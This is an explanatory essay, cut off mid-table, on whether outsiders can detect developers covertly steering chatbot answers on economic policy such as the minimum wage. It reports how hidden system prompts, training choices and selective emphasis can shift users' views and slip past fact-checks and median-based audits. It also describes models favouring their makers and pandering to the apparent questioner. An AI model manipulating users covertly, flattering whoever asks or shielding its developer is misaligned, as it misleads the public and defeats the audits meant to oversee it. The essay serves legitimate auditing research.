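# Can Outsiders Detect Developer Steering of AI Answers on Economic Policy?

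## What developer steering is and what an outsider would have to prove

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI turn these models into assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok), which people ask about taxes, trade, wages and regulation much as they would use a search engine. The companies make many choices that affect the answers, and users see few of those choices. Developer steering occurs when a developer deliberately moves a model's answers on a contested question in a chosen direction. A lean is a measured tendency of the answers towards one side of such a question, whatever its cause.

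A hypothetical developer wants its model to sound sceptical of minimum-wage increases, so that a user who asks whether their state should raise its minimum wage comes away with more doubts than before. The model can do this without saying anything false or refusing to discuss the subject. Could someone outside the company show that this had happened?

Experimental evidence suggests that such an effort could work. In a preregistered randomized experiment, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 1,523 Americans to support or oppose four policy proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before most decisions, participants discussed the proposal with a model for three minutes. Some chats used a model with a hidden instruction to argue one side, while others used the same models with instructions only to stay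 on topic and behave naturally. The steered chats moved people towards the argued side by 10.6 percentage points relative to the unsteered ones. The unsteered chats had no detectable effect (an estimate of −0.2 points), even though the researchers had picked the most conservative-leaning and most liberal-leaning models they could find on each topic. In an exploratory breakdown, persuasion was strongest on taxes.

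The experiment measured stances immediately after a single conversation, so it doesn't show how long the shift lasts. Aldahoul and colleagues expect it to fade. They call their instruction gentle, but it told the model to argue a side. A developer trying to avoid detection would probably choose a milder instruction, and these figures don't show what effect that would have. Still, the experiment gives a reason to distinguish a lean from steering, since only steering moved participants' stances.

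### How an assistant is made and served

In the first stage, pre-training, the developer gathers a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and trains the model to predict it. The resulting base model can continue a document but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. A developer could tilt economic answers at this stage through its choice of text, for instance by leaving out the publications of some research institutes or by including the business press several times.

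The training text also has a political slant, which may be unintended. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the public training data of three models and classified the documents by political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.66 to 6.29. Across eight policy issues, including economic policy and social welfare, the stances in the data correlated strongly with those the models expressed (r = 0.88). A correlation over eight issues does not prove that the data produced the models' stances, but it makes an unplanned lean plausible.

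Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or tuned model. The developer first gives the model example answers to imitate. It then provides pairs of answers with a judgment on which is better, and training shifts the model towards the preferred kind. The hypothetical developer could commission example answers that open with job losses, or tell the people who compare answers to prefer those with more caveats about wage floors. A model's politics can also shift at this stage without any announced political aim. Aldahoul and colleagues found the tuned versions of three model families well to the left of their base versions. Some companies publish a description of the behaviour they train towards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains one such document and acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with it.

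The finished model then goes into a product, whose operator usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that comes before the user's message and that the user does not normally see. In the minimum-wage case, one sentence telling the model to stress the risks to small employers whenever wage floors come up would be enough. Such an instruction takes almost no effort to add, works immediately and can be removed just as quickly. OpenAI has pledged never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Anthropic publishes some of its instructions, but according to its *System prompts* page, it publishes only one version for current models, and chats with web search switched on use others.

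More machinery sits around the model. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, split the path from question to answer into nine layers, several of which offer a developer some room:

- Routing decides which version of a model handles a request. A developer could send questions on economic policy to a version with different training.
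- Search and other tools bring in outside pages. A developer could rank an employers' federation above a labour-economics department.
- Memory and custom instructions carry over what the user said before. These can tilt an answer with no help from the developer, if the user has already complained about payroll costs.
- Filters and other processing can alter or block a draft answer before the user sees it.

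Together these make up a deployment, meaning the model as a particular product serves it.

### The app, the API and levels of access

Most people use a model through a chat app. Programmers and most researchers use the API (application programming interface), through which their own software sends a question to a model and receives the raw answer. Testing at scale is cheaper through the API, and researchers can control more settings. But the API also leaves out much of the machinery just described. For example, Anthropic's updates to its app prompts do not apply to the API.

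The difference between the API and the app matters more for some questions than for others. Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API, and adding the apps' publicly circulated system prompts to the API requests did not close the gap. One test presented a personal dispute in two versions, with the moral position reversed, and counted how often the model took the writer's side both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in about 27% of cases through the API and about 56% in the app. None of the tests concerned economic policy, but a model's readiness to agree with whoever is asking is close to what political auditors would worry about.

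*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports a starker case, involving a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored about the same for endorsing the claim through the API (74.8) and on the web (71.7). Within three months the web score had fallen almost to zero while the API score stayed at 75, though the model name had not changed. Other models scored higher on the web than through the API, so researchers cannot apply a standard correction. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) also notes that companies make many updates silently, so the model being tested can change while its name stays the same.

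If the developer in the minimum-wage example put its instruction in the app's system prompt, an outsider who tests only the API will not detect it.

What else an outsider can do depends on access, and the literature does not use its terms uniformly.

- Black-box access is the ability to send questions and read answers, and nothing more. Anybody with an account has it.
- Grey-box access covers the ground in between. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) it means a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) it means the records of a deployment, including logs and the system prompts in force, without the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour).
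- White-box access is the ability to inspect the weights and the model's internal activity. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* also counts the training data under this heading. The narrower sense is more useful for questions of steering, because weights can show what a model does and training records can show what somebody did to it.
- Outside-the-box access, a term from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, is access to information about how the company developed and deployed the system.

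*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, since it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. It also claims that such results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. Given the findings on apps and APIs, that claim looks too strong unless the auditor queries the same deployment that the public uses.

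### Why economic policy is a hard case

An outsider can mark a model wrong if it misstates the boiling point of water, but questions about economic policy seldom have an agreed answer to check against. For example, economists have studied California's $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers with overlapping data and still disagree about its effects. *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) estimates that employment fell by about 3.5% after two years. *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) uses the same two official sources, and its estimates range from a 0.29% fall in employment to a 0.26% rise for each 1% rise in wages, depending on the specification. A third study, from the University of California, Berkeley, found no loss of employment, an 11% rise in weekly wages and a rise in prices of about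 1.5%, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Our hypothetical developer could steer answers using only the findings in this dispute. Its model's answers could open with the 3.5% decline, mention the other findings in a subordinate clause, and pass any fact-check.

Values add a further complication, because data alone can't determine how to weigh a policy's harms against its gains. The Kent A. Clark Center at the University of Chicago, which polls a panel of prominent economists, once asked them about a federal minimum wage of $9 an hour. When asked whether the increase would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 34% agreed, 32% disagreed and 24% were uncertain. When asked whether the costs were small enough to make the policy desirable, 47% agreed and 11% disagreed. So a fair number of these economists weighed the harm against the gains and endorsed the policy without rejecting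 the prediction of harm.

Even the factual half of the question depends on wording. When the Kent A. Clark Center asked whether a $15 minimum wage would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states, Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley objected that the answer would change if the question were about a substantial reduction. Abhijit Banerjee of MIT asked what to answer if wages doubled and employment fell by 1%. A model that says yes to "lower" and no to "substantially lower" may be careful rather than slanted. To call an answer slanted, an outsider needs a standard to compare it with, and there is no generally accepted standard for the minimum wage.

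Developers also have money at stake in some of these questions. AI regulation affects their costs directly, and taxes on capital fall on the companies and their shareholders. Antitrust matters to the larger ones. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already forbids the biggest platforms from ranking their own products above those of rivals, and *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) notes a similar Californian bill. The paper also gives the example of a DeepSeek model that was shown a news report that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data. Asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, the model said no, describing the accusation as an unproven claim by a competitor. The researchers selected this answer because it was unusually favourable, and a disinterested lawyer might also give it. A financial motive makes steering more plausible, but it is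 not evidence that steering took place. The minimum wage is a useful running example partly because a software company has only a modest stake in it, which makes it harder to mistake motive for proof.

### Three claims that need different evidence

An outsider who accuses the hypothetical developer could be claiming that the answers lean, that something the developer did caused the lean, or that the developer intended it. In public debate, people tend to treat these claims as one.

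To show that a model leans one way, an outsider has to ask it many questions, repeatedly and in several wordings, and compare the answers with a stated definition of the middle. A single transcript is almost never enough. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a covert kind of bias that works through selective caveats and unequal scrutiny, where each choice is defensible alone and the pattern appears only in aggregate. For example, a warning about job losses is reasonable in an answer on the minimum wage. But if that warning appears in nine answers out of ten, and answers about leaving the wage unchanged never include a matching warning about low pay, the difference needs explaining.

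To show that a developer caused a lean, an outsider must compare two sets of answers that differ, as nearly as possible, only in what the developer did, such as answers with and without a system prompt or before and after an update. Without that comparison, the outsider cannot rule out the slant of web text, the pages a search returned, or the user's phrasing. A developer can also cause a lean by accident. For example, one that favours business journalism in its training data because the prose is clean may end up with a model whose answers are sceptical of minimum wages.

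Intent is what people at the company were trying to do. The best evidence of it is in instructions, guidelines for the people who rate answers, and internal messages, nearly all of which are kept inside the company. At best, outsiders can usually hope to find a change so narrow and well aimed that it is hard to believe it was an accident.

Finke and Casper found strong evidence that some companies' models favour their makers, but they say plainly that their experiments do not show why. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They then tested whether each company's models treated their maker more favourably than other models did, after allowing for how favourable each model was in general. On a scale where 0 is even treatment and 1 is the greatest favouritism possible, they estimated 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for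 Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI, all very unlikely to be due to chance. They found no such effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google. The companies may have intended the favouritism, or produced it as a side effect of other choices (training on employees' writing, for example), or the models may have developed it without anyone having trained for it.

Steering also does not always result in a lean. Suppose the hypothetical model's answers would have favoured minimum-wage increases without steering. The developer makes them more sceptical, and they end up at the midpoint of the outsider's scale. The outsider would then measure no lean, even though the developer had steered the model.

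## Measuring which way a model leans on economic questions

An outsider needs a scale to say that the steered minimum-wage model landed at the midpoint. Researchers have built such scales with four main instruments: surveys that make the model pick from fixed options, open-ended questions whose answers a person or another model scores, conjoint experiments (hypothetical policies whose features the researcher varies systematically), and tests of whether the model can predict published economic findings. These instruments measure different things, and the same model can score left of centre on one and right of centre on another.

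### Forced-choice surveys

The easiest approach is to give a model questions from an existing opinion survey and accept only the survey's answer options. Thousands of people have already answered the same questions, so the researcher can place the model among them. Aldahoul and colleagues, who ran the persuasion experiment with hidden instructions, also asked 43 models 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. They told each model to pretend to be a US voter and answer with one word, "Support" or "Oppose". They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the one dimension along which respondents' answers differ most, and gave every person and every model a score on it. They did the same with the 2024 survey.

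The scores were rescaled to make issues comparable, with the average strong Democrat at 0 and the average strong Republican at 1. Roughly half of the models' positions fell below 0, to the left of the average strong Democrat, and only about 3% fell above 1. The tilt varied across economic subjects. On government spending and welfare, a large majority of models fell below 0, while on taxes most fell between 0 and 1.

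| | Government spending (2022) | Welfare and housing (2024) | Taxes (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| GPT 5.4 | −0.24 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | −0.24 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4 | −0.24 | −0.41 | 0.71 |

On taxes, GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet have exactly the median voter's score, and Grok 4 is well to the right of it. On spending, GPT 5.4 is to the left of strong Democrats. An outsider who asked about only one of these issues would reach a different conclusion about GPT 5.4 depending on which one they chose, and a single score for "economic policy" would hide the difference between them.

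The identical scores in the table also suggest that the measure is coarse. Forty-six questions over eight issues is about six per issue, so changing one or two answers can probably change a model's score a lot. An auditor who suspects steering on the minimum wage would need many more questions on that subject.

The result also depends on the comparison group. When the same researchers had the models vote on bills as members of Congress, the models were spread out between the two parties, but compared with voters, every model was on the Democratic side. The models may look moderate in Congress partly because of noise, since the text of a bill often doesn't show which party favoured it, and the models' votes were scattered.

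Some questionnaires are also poorly built. Many early studies used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements with little documentation of how it was developed. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared it with items from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, using 11 older models and 30 ways of posing each statement. GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse to work should not expect society's support, which counts as a right-wing answer, but also that the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, which counts as a left-wing one. A researcher who used only one of these statements would therefore have found a right-wing or left-wing lean depending on which one they chose.

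Faulborn and colleagues' formula deals with this habit of agreeing. For the left-wing statements, they subtract the share the model disagrees with from the share it agrees with, and they do the same for the right-wing statements. The lean is then:

lean = (right-wing score − left-wing score) / 2

The score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and a model that agrees with everything scores 0. On the Political Compass Test, however, a tendency to agree moves a model's score to the right. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, counted 36 statements on which agreement is right-wing and only 20 on which it is left-wing. Nearly all of the imbalance is in the social questions, and the economic ones split 11 to 10.

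Statements also differ in how readily they draw a partisan answer. To account for this when measuring socio-economic bias, *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) uses item response theory, the method exam designers use to estimate how hard each question is.

### Open-ended answers and the people or models that score them

Users rarely demand one-word answers, so other researchers let the model write freely and then classify its answers. In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six models and counted how often each gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, including answers favouring higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system. The figure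 was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. The test covered only short answers, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (2026), and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said they aim for neutrality.

This kind of count favors balanced answers, which is a reasonable standard for the minimum wage but a poor one where the evidence clearly supports one side. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus. The count also does not measure emphasis, so the hypothetical model that leads with job losses and plays down the other findings would still be counted as giving both sides.

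Researchers can also ask members of the public which answers are slanted. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected 180,126 ratings from 10,007 Americans, who judged answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. On 18 of the 30 questions, users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports that Republicans and Democrats agreed on the overall direction of the slant, and that raters found Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

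Ratings like these measure how an answer comes across to readers, which matters if the concern is influence on the public. But Westwood, Grimmer and Hall acknowledge in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* that readers can see a slant in a plain statement of fact. A correct summary of minimum wage research might seem left-wing to an employer and right-wing to a union organiser.

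Human raters are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a judge model, which is a language model that scores other models' answers. Aldahoul and colleagues took users' questions from 1,019 real political conversations with older versions of ChatGPT and put them to five newer models. Three judge models, none of them among those five, labelled each answer liberal, conservative or neutral. The judges were not shown which model had written it, and each answer got the label that at least two of them chose. Most of each newer model's answers were neutral, but all five models leaned liberal on balance, by between 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 23.5 (Mistral Large 3).

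The judges often disagreed. Their average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was only 0.38. A majority vote reduces the effect of one erratic judge, but not of a bias that all three share. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models identified far-left content correctly 19.2% of the time and far-right content only 2.0% of the time. If a judge has the same tendencies when it scores answers on wages or taxes, it will exaggerate every model's leftward lean. Comparisons between models would be less affected if the judge makes the same mistakes about each of them.

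The standard safeguard is to have people label a sample of answers and compare the judge's labels with theirs. Faulborn and colleagues did this and found that their ready-made classifier performed badly. They then trained it on 1,320 hand-labelled answers and discarded every answer it classified with less than 90% confidence, which removed about a third of the data. On the rest, it scored 0.93 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure. The discarded answers were presumably the ambiguous ones, and a developer who steered with caveats and changes of emphasis would produce many of those.

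### Conjoint experiments

A conjoint experiment can reveal a model's priorities without asking for its opinion on any well-known controversy. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) told GPT-4o-mini to act as a minister or central-bank governor and score a proposed policy from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt). The five policies were a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate decision, a trade liberalisation, a tax reform and a regulatory reform. Each came with forecasts for seven outcomes, each either high or low. This gave 2⁷ = 128 combinations per policy and 640 scenarios in all, and the model scored every scenario 100 times.

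Every combination of outcomes appears equally often, so comparing average scores isolates the effect of each outcome. Scenarios with high unemployment averaged 53 and those with low unemployment averaged 69, which means high unemployment lowered a policy's score by about 16 points. Environmental harm and inequality each lowered it by about 14, financial instability by 13, public debt by 9 and inflation by 7. High growth raised it by only 3. Chupilkin repeated the stimulus scenario with four other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and unemployment had the largest effect in all of them.

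Chupilkin describes this as "what some may call a left of center orientation", but the ranking depends partly on how the experiment defines high and low. "Low" growth was still half a percentage point above the baseline, so no scenario included a slowdown. "High" inflation was 5%, and 15% would probably have lowered a policy's score by much more than 7 points. No economists or voters scored the same scenarios, so there is no human benchmark for how much weight a centrist would give each outcome.

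These problems matter less when an auditor gives the same scenarios to two versions of a model, because the definitions stay fixed and only the weight each version gives to each outcome can differ. The auditor could, for example, describe a minimum-wage increase and vary the forecasts for jobs, pay and prices. If the new version gave job losses twice as much weight as the old one did, that would be worth investigating, even if each score looked reasonable.

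### Testing predictions against published findings

The instruments so far measure opinions, priorities or presentation. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether models make more mistakes in one political direction than in the other. It uses EconCausal, a collection of 10,490 cause-and-effect claims from studies in leading economics and finance journals. Each claim consists of a treatment (such as a minimum-wage increase), an outcome (such as employment), a paragraph of context and the effect the study found (positive, negative, insignificant or mixed). The model sees everything except the effect and has to predict it.

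The researchers then looked for claims on which ideology would matter. They asked four models, without showing them the study's result, what effect a supporter of government intervention would expect and what effect a supporter of free markets would expect, and took the majority answer to each question. They classed a claim as contested if the two expectations differed, which gave 1,056 contested claims, or 10.1% of the total. Using language models to sort the claims is a little circular, but two economics professors reviewed 126 of the classifications, and one accepted 94% of them and the other 98%.

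In 878 of the contested claims, the published result matched one of the two expectations. It favoured the intervention side in 507 and the market side in 371. Lee and colleagues calculated two statistics from these:

accuracy gap = accuracy on intervention-side claims − accuracy on market-side claims

directional error = 100 × (errors towards intervention − errors towards the market) / all errors

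The accuracy gap and the directional error are both positive when a model tilts towards intervention. Suppose a model gets 45 of 60 intervention-side claims right (75%) and 24 of 40 market-side claims right (60%). The accuracy gap is +15 percentage points. Of the model's 31 errors, suppose 12 match what an interventionist would expect, 9 match what a market supporter would expect, and 10 match neither. The directional error is 100 × (12 − 9) / 31, or about +9.7. If only 9 errors had matched the interventionist's expectations and 13 had matched neither side's, the directional error would have been zero with the same accuracy gap.

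Lee and colleagues tested 20 models. Contested claims were harder for all of them, and 17 were more accurate when the evidence favoured intervention than when it favoured markets. On average, the models got 70.3% of intervention-side claims right and 59.8% of market-side claims, a gap of 10.5 points. The gap averaged 8.5 points for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and 14.2 points for open ones. Directional error averaged +2.3 for closed models and +7.3 for open ones, and was positive for 15 of the 20 models.

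| Model | Accuracy, intervention side (%) | Accuracy, market side (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | Directional error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-8B | 75.5 | 55.3 | +20.3 | +16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6 | 55.8 | +12.8 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4 | 64.2 | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1 | 75.5 | +1.6 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6 | 83.0 | −0.4 | −7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6 | 69.5 | −0.9 | −5.9 |
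| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4 | 71.7 | −3.3 | −10.2 |

The three exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and, by a small margin, Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the usual pattern.

The gap was largest in healthcare (20.2 points) and in welfare and redistribution (14.7). It was more moderate in labour economics, which includes minimum-wage studies, and smallest in trade (1.0), though trade had only 38 claims.

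One innocent explanation is that the market-side claims happened to be harder. To check, the researchers had GPT-5-mini rate the difficulty of each claim from 1 to 5. They then paired claims from the two sides that matched in subject and difficulty, which left 352 on each side. The gap shrank only slightly, to 9.5 points, and the same 17 models still had a gap. GPT-5-mini was also one of the models tested, so the matching may have missed kinds of difficulty it can't recognise. Rewording the prompt didn't remove the gap either.

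A second innocent explanation is harder to rule out. The gap could arise from a model reflecting only which kind of result journals publish more often. Among the 878 claims, 57.7% favour the intervention side. A model that ignored the question and guessed the interventionist answer 57.7% of the time would be right on 57.7% of the intervention-side claims and 42.3% of the market-side ones. That gap of 15.4 points is larger than the average that Lee and colleagues observed. The model's directional error would still be zero, because its wrong guesses would be equally common in both directions.

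The real models behaved somewhat like this. When they chose one side's expected answer, they chose the interventionist one 59.5% of the time. Directional error is therefore more informative on the full set of claims, and it is small for closed models. After matching made the two sides equal in number, directional error was positive for 18 models rather than 15, but a model that kept guessing at the old rate would also produce that result. Lee and colleagues note that published studies may not represent the true distribution of effects, and they do not attribute the pattern to ideology alone.

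The answer key also has limits, because each correct answer rests on one study. For California's fast-food minimum wage, the correct prediction for employment would be "negative" if the claim came from Clemens and colleagues and "insignificant" if it came from the Berkeley study. A factual test would also miss steering that affects only the order and emphasis of the points in an answer.

### How the format and the questioner change the result

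Aldahoul and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both the survey and the replayed conversations. In the survey it had to support or oppose each proposal, and its answers on government spending put it to the left of strong Democrats. In the conversations it could answer freely, and the judges labelled 79.6% of its answers neutral. The two sets of questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but much of the contrast probably comes from the format. A survey that accepts only "Support" or "Oppose" doesn't allow an answer that sets out both sides. It shows which way the model leans when it has to choose, which is useful to someone who plans to have it grade policy proposals, but it is a poor guide to what a person who asks about the minimum wage will read.

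Aldahoul and colleagues found that removing the role-play from the survey question changed fairly few answers. However, when they asked the models to answer "as an LLM", several refused to take any positions. Restricting the answer format can also shift a model's score. When Faulborn and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 5, models moved away from their average score on free-text prompts, in no consistent direction.

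Grok's results depend heavily on the choice of questions. In May 2026, a month before the Washington Post's test, Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). In the Post's test, Grok gave one-sided left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Aldahoul and colleagues' conversations suggest an explanation: Grok 4.1 Fast leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on economic systems. Because critics could cite one test or another to accuse xAI of steering in either direction, auditors have good reason to finalize their questions before they see any answers.

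Answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models a large set of questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared their answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. On the 500 most partisan questions, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70–77% of items when the prompt said nothing about the asker. When the researchers added the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," the share fell to 14–43%. An equivalent sentence from a progressive Democrat raised the original share only to 85–93%. By their main measure, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left.

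Törnberg and Schimmel's explanation is that the models already treat an unidentified asker as someone who wants a left-leaning answer. Even with no identity given, the models named the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time when asked which answer the asker wanted to hear. When asked to describe that person, they nearly always suggested a researcher, a pollster or an academic. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right, an audit partly measures a model's tendency to tell the auditor what they seem to want to hear, which is known as sycophancy.

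A model could treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift. They argue that it can't explain all of it, because the models that leaned furthest left at the start moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80), whereas a model with a firm ideology should move less. But that correlation comes from six models, and a model that starts further left has more room to move right.

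In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the researchers asked the 30 most partisan questions and introduced the asker as a student doing homework, an ordinary American or a retiree. The answers moved to the right by at most 0.035 on their scale, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. So the leftward lean persists for users who reveal nothing about their politics, not just for researchers. But the measured lean does not apply to users who do reveal their politics, who may get quite different advice on the minimum wage than an auditor who sends only the question. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that auditors vary the asker's identity and report how far the results move.

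### Why a lean is not evidence of steering

Suppose an auditor follows all of this advice and finds that the hypothetical model's answers clearly lean against minimum-wage increases, whatever the format and whoever asks. The developer might have trained the model to lean this way, or the lean might be an accident of the training data. The answers could be identical in both cases, so asking more questions of the same kind would only help the auditor estimate the lean more precisely.

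The pattern across companies also makes deliberate steering a weak general explanation. The 17 models that did better on intervention-side claims came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Alibaba. These six companies are unlikely to have separately decided to make their models worse at predicting market-friendly results. Similar training text, similar post-training and the make-up of the economics literature are simpler explanations. Comparing a model with its competitors is one way to remove the shared part of its lean from the measurement.

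A model can lean the opposite way from what its developer says it wants. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its model Arya on Christian values and conservative principles. In the Washington Post's test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, according to The Decoder. Someone who inferred Gab's aims from that result would conclude that it was promoting the left.

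The lack of the usual lean is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic might have adjusted Claude Opus 4.6 to be friendlier to markets, which would fit its results on the economic claims. But the three models that were most accurate on contested claims (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast) came from three different companies, and all had accuracy gaps within 3.3 points of zero. Better models may rely less on guessing the more common answer. That wouldn't explain why Opus's errors leaned towards the market, but its directional error of −10.2 isn't enough to establish the cause.

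Developers influence these results. In *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026), Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan points out that companies' decisions when building AI tools can shape the values in them. But many of those decisions, including some in post-training, have no political purpose.

The Decoder goes further in its report on the Post's test, concluding that the results suggest deliberate intervention. Grok's answers leaned left on many subjects but were exclusively right-leaning on trans rights, where they matched Elon Musk's public stance. The conclusion could be right, since a departure on one subject is more suspicious than a general lean. But the Post asked about many subjects, and an owner with many public opinions will agree with his company's model on some of them by coincidence. To establish that someone intervened, an outsider would need to know how Grok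 answered before the supposed intervention, or what instructions it was running under.

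## Comparing a model with its competitors and with other copies of itself

Models from different companies are trained on much the same web text and tend to lean the same way, so an outsider can look for steering by comparing a model with its competitors. If nearly every answer the hypothetical developer's model gives about the minimum wage includes a warning of job losses, and its competitors' answers seldom do, web text is unlikely to explain the difference. The outsider also doesn't have to decide what a neutral answer would look like.

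Comparing models can also prevent false accusations. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studied the refusals of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, on Chinese politics. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of the prompts in an existing collection of 1,156 on that subject. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful that any company would block. The paper calls refusals common to the whole industry "global censorship" and refusals peculiar to one model "local censorship". Only local censorship gives an outsider evidence about a particular developer.

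### How the audit works

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical test that needs only black-box access. The auditor chooses a target model, a domain where they suspect the provider of shaping answers, and a set of baseline models. The baselines don't have to be unbiased, but they should come from different companies and differ in design and training, so that they are unlikely to share one provider's policy. A language model then writes questions on sensitive topics in the domain, and the auditor asks every model the same questions.

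Arbabi and Kerschbaum score the answers in two ways. One uses embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A separate model produces them, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is treated as an arrow, the cosine distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so it is 0 when the arrows point the same way. For each question q, the target's distance is its average cosine distance from the other K − 1 models:

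δ(q) = [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ cosine distance(target's answer, model k's answer)

The target's deviation score is the average of δ(q) over all the questions. With four models, a target whose answer is 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 away from the other three has a δ(q) of 0.05 for that question. The auditor calculates the same score for the baselines, leaving the target out, and uses a t-test to check whether the target's average is higher than chance would explain.

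This score measures how far an answer is from the baselines, but not in which direction. An answer that stresses job losses could get the same score as one that stresses higher pay, or one that differs only in style.

The other score comes from a judge model, which rates each answer on a scale that runs, in its longest version, from 1 (neutral and factual) to 10 (outright refusal or censorship). The step from 2 to 3 need not be as large as the step from 8 to 9, so Arbabi and Kerschbaum use medians instead of averages:

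d(q) = target's rating − median rating of the baselines

The overall result is the median of d(q) across the questions. Its significance is tested by drawing new sets of questions at random from the original set 20,000 times and measuring how much the median varies.

The median can miss mild steering. If an instruction about wage floors adds two points to the target's rating on 40 questions out of 100 and nothing on the other 60, the median deviation is zero and the judge test doesn't detect the steering. An auditor of economic answers should also report the average deviation, or the share of questions on which the target differs noticeably from the comparison models.

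### DeepSeek on China and Meta on Meta

Arbabi and Kerschbaum compared eight deployments of AI models. Two were of DeepSeek-R1, on DeepSeek's own service and on Amazon's cloud platform. Two were of Llama 4, as the Meta AI chatbot and as Llama 4 Maverick, the version whose weights Meta released. The other four were of models from Anthropic, Cohere, AI21 and Mistral. Newer versions have since replaced all of these models. The study used 100 questions on politically sensitive Chinese topics, 100 on sensitive American topics and 50 on topics awkward for Meta.

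| Questions | Deployment | Embedding deviation | Average of the other models | Judge's gap (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's service | 0.056 | 0.023 | +6 |
| China | DeepSeek-R1, Amazon | 0.029 | 0.032 | −0.5 |
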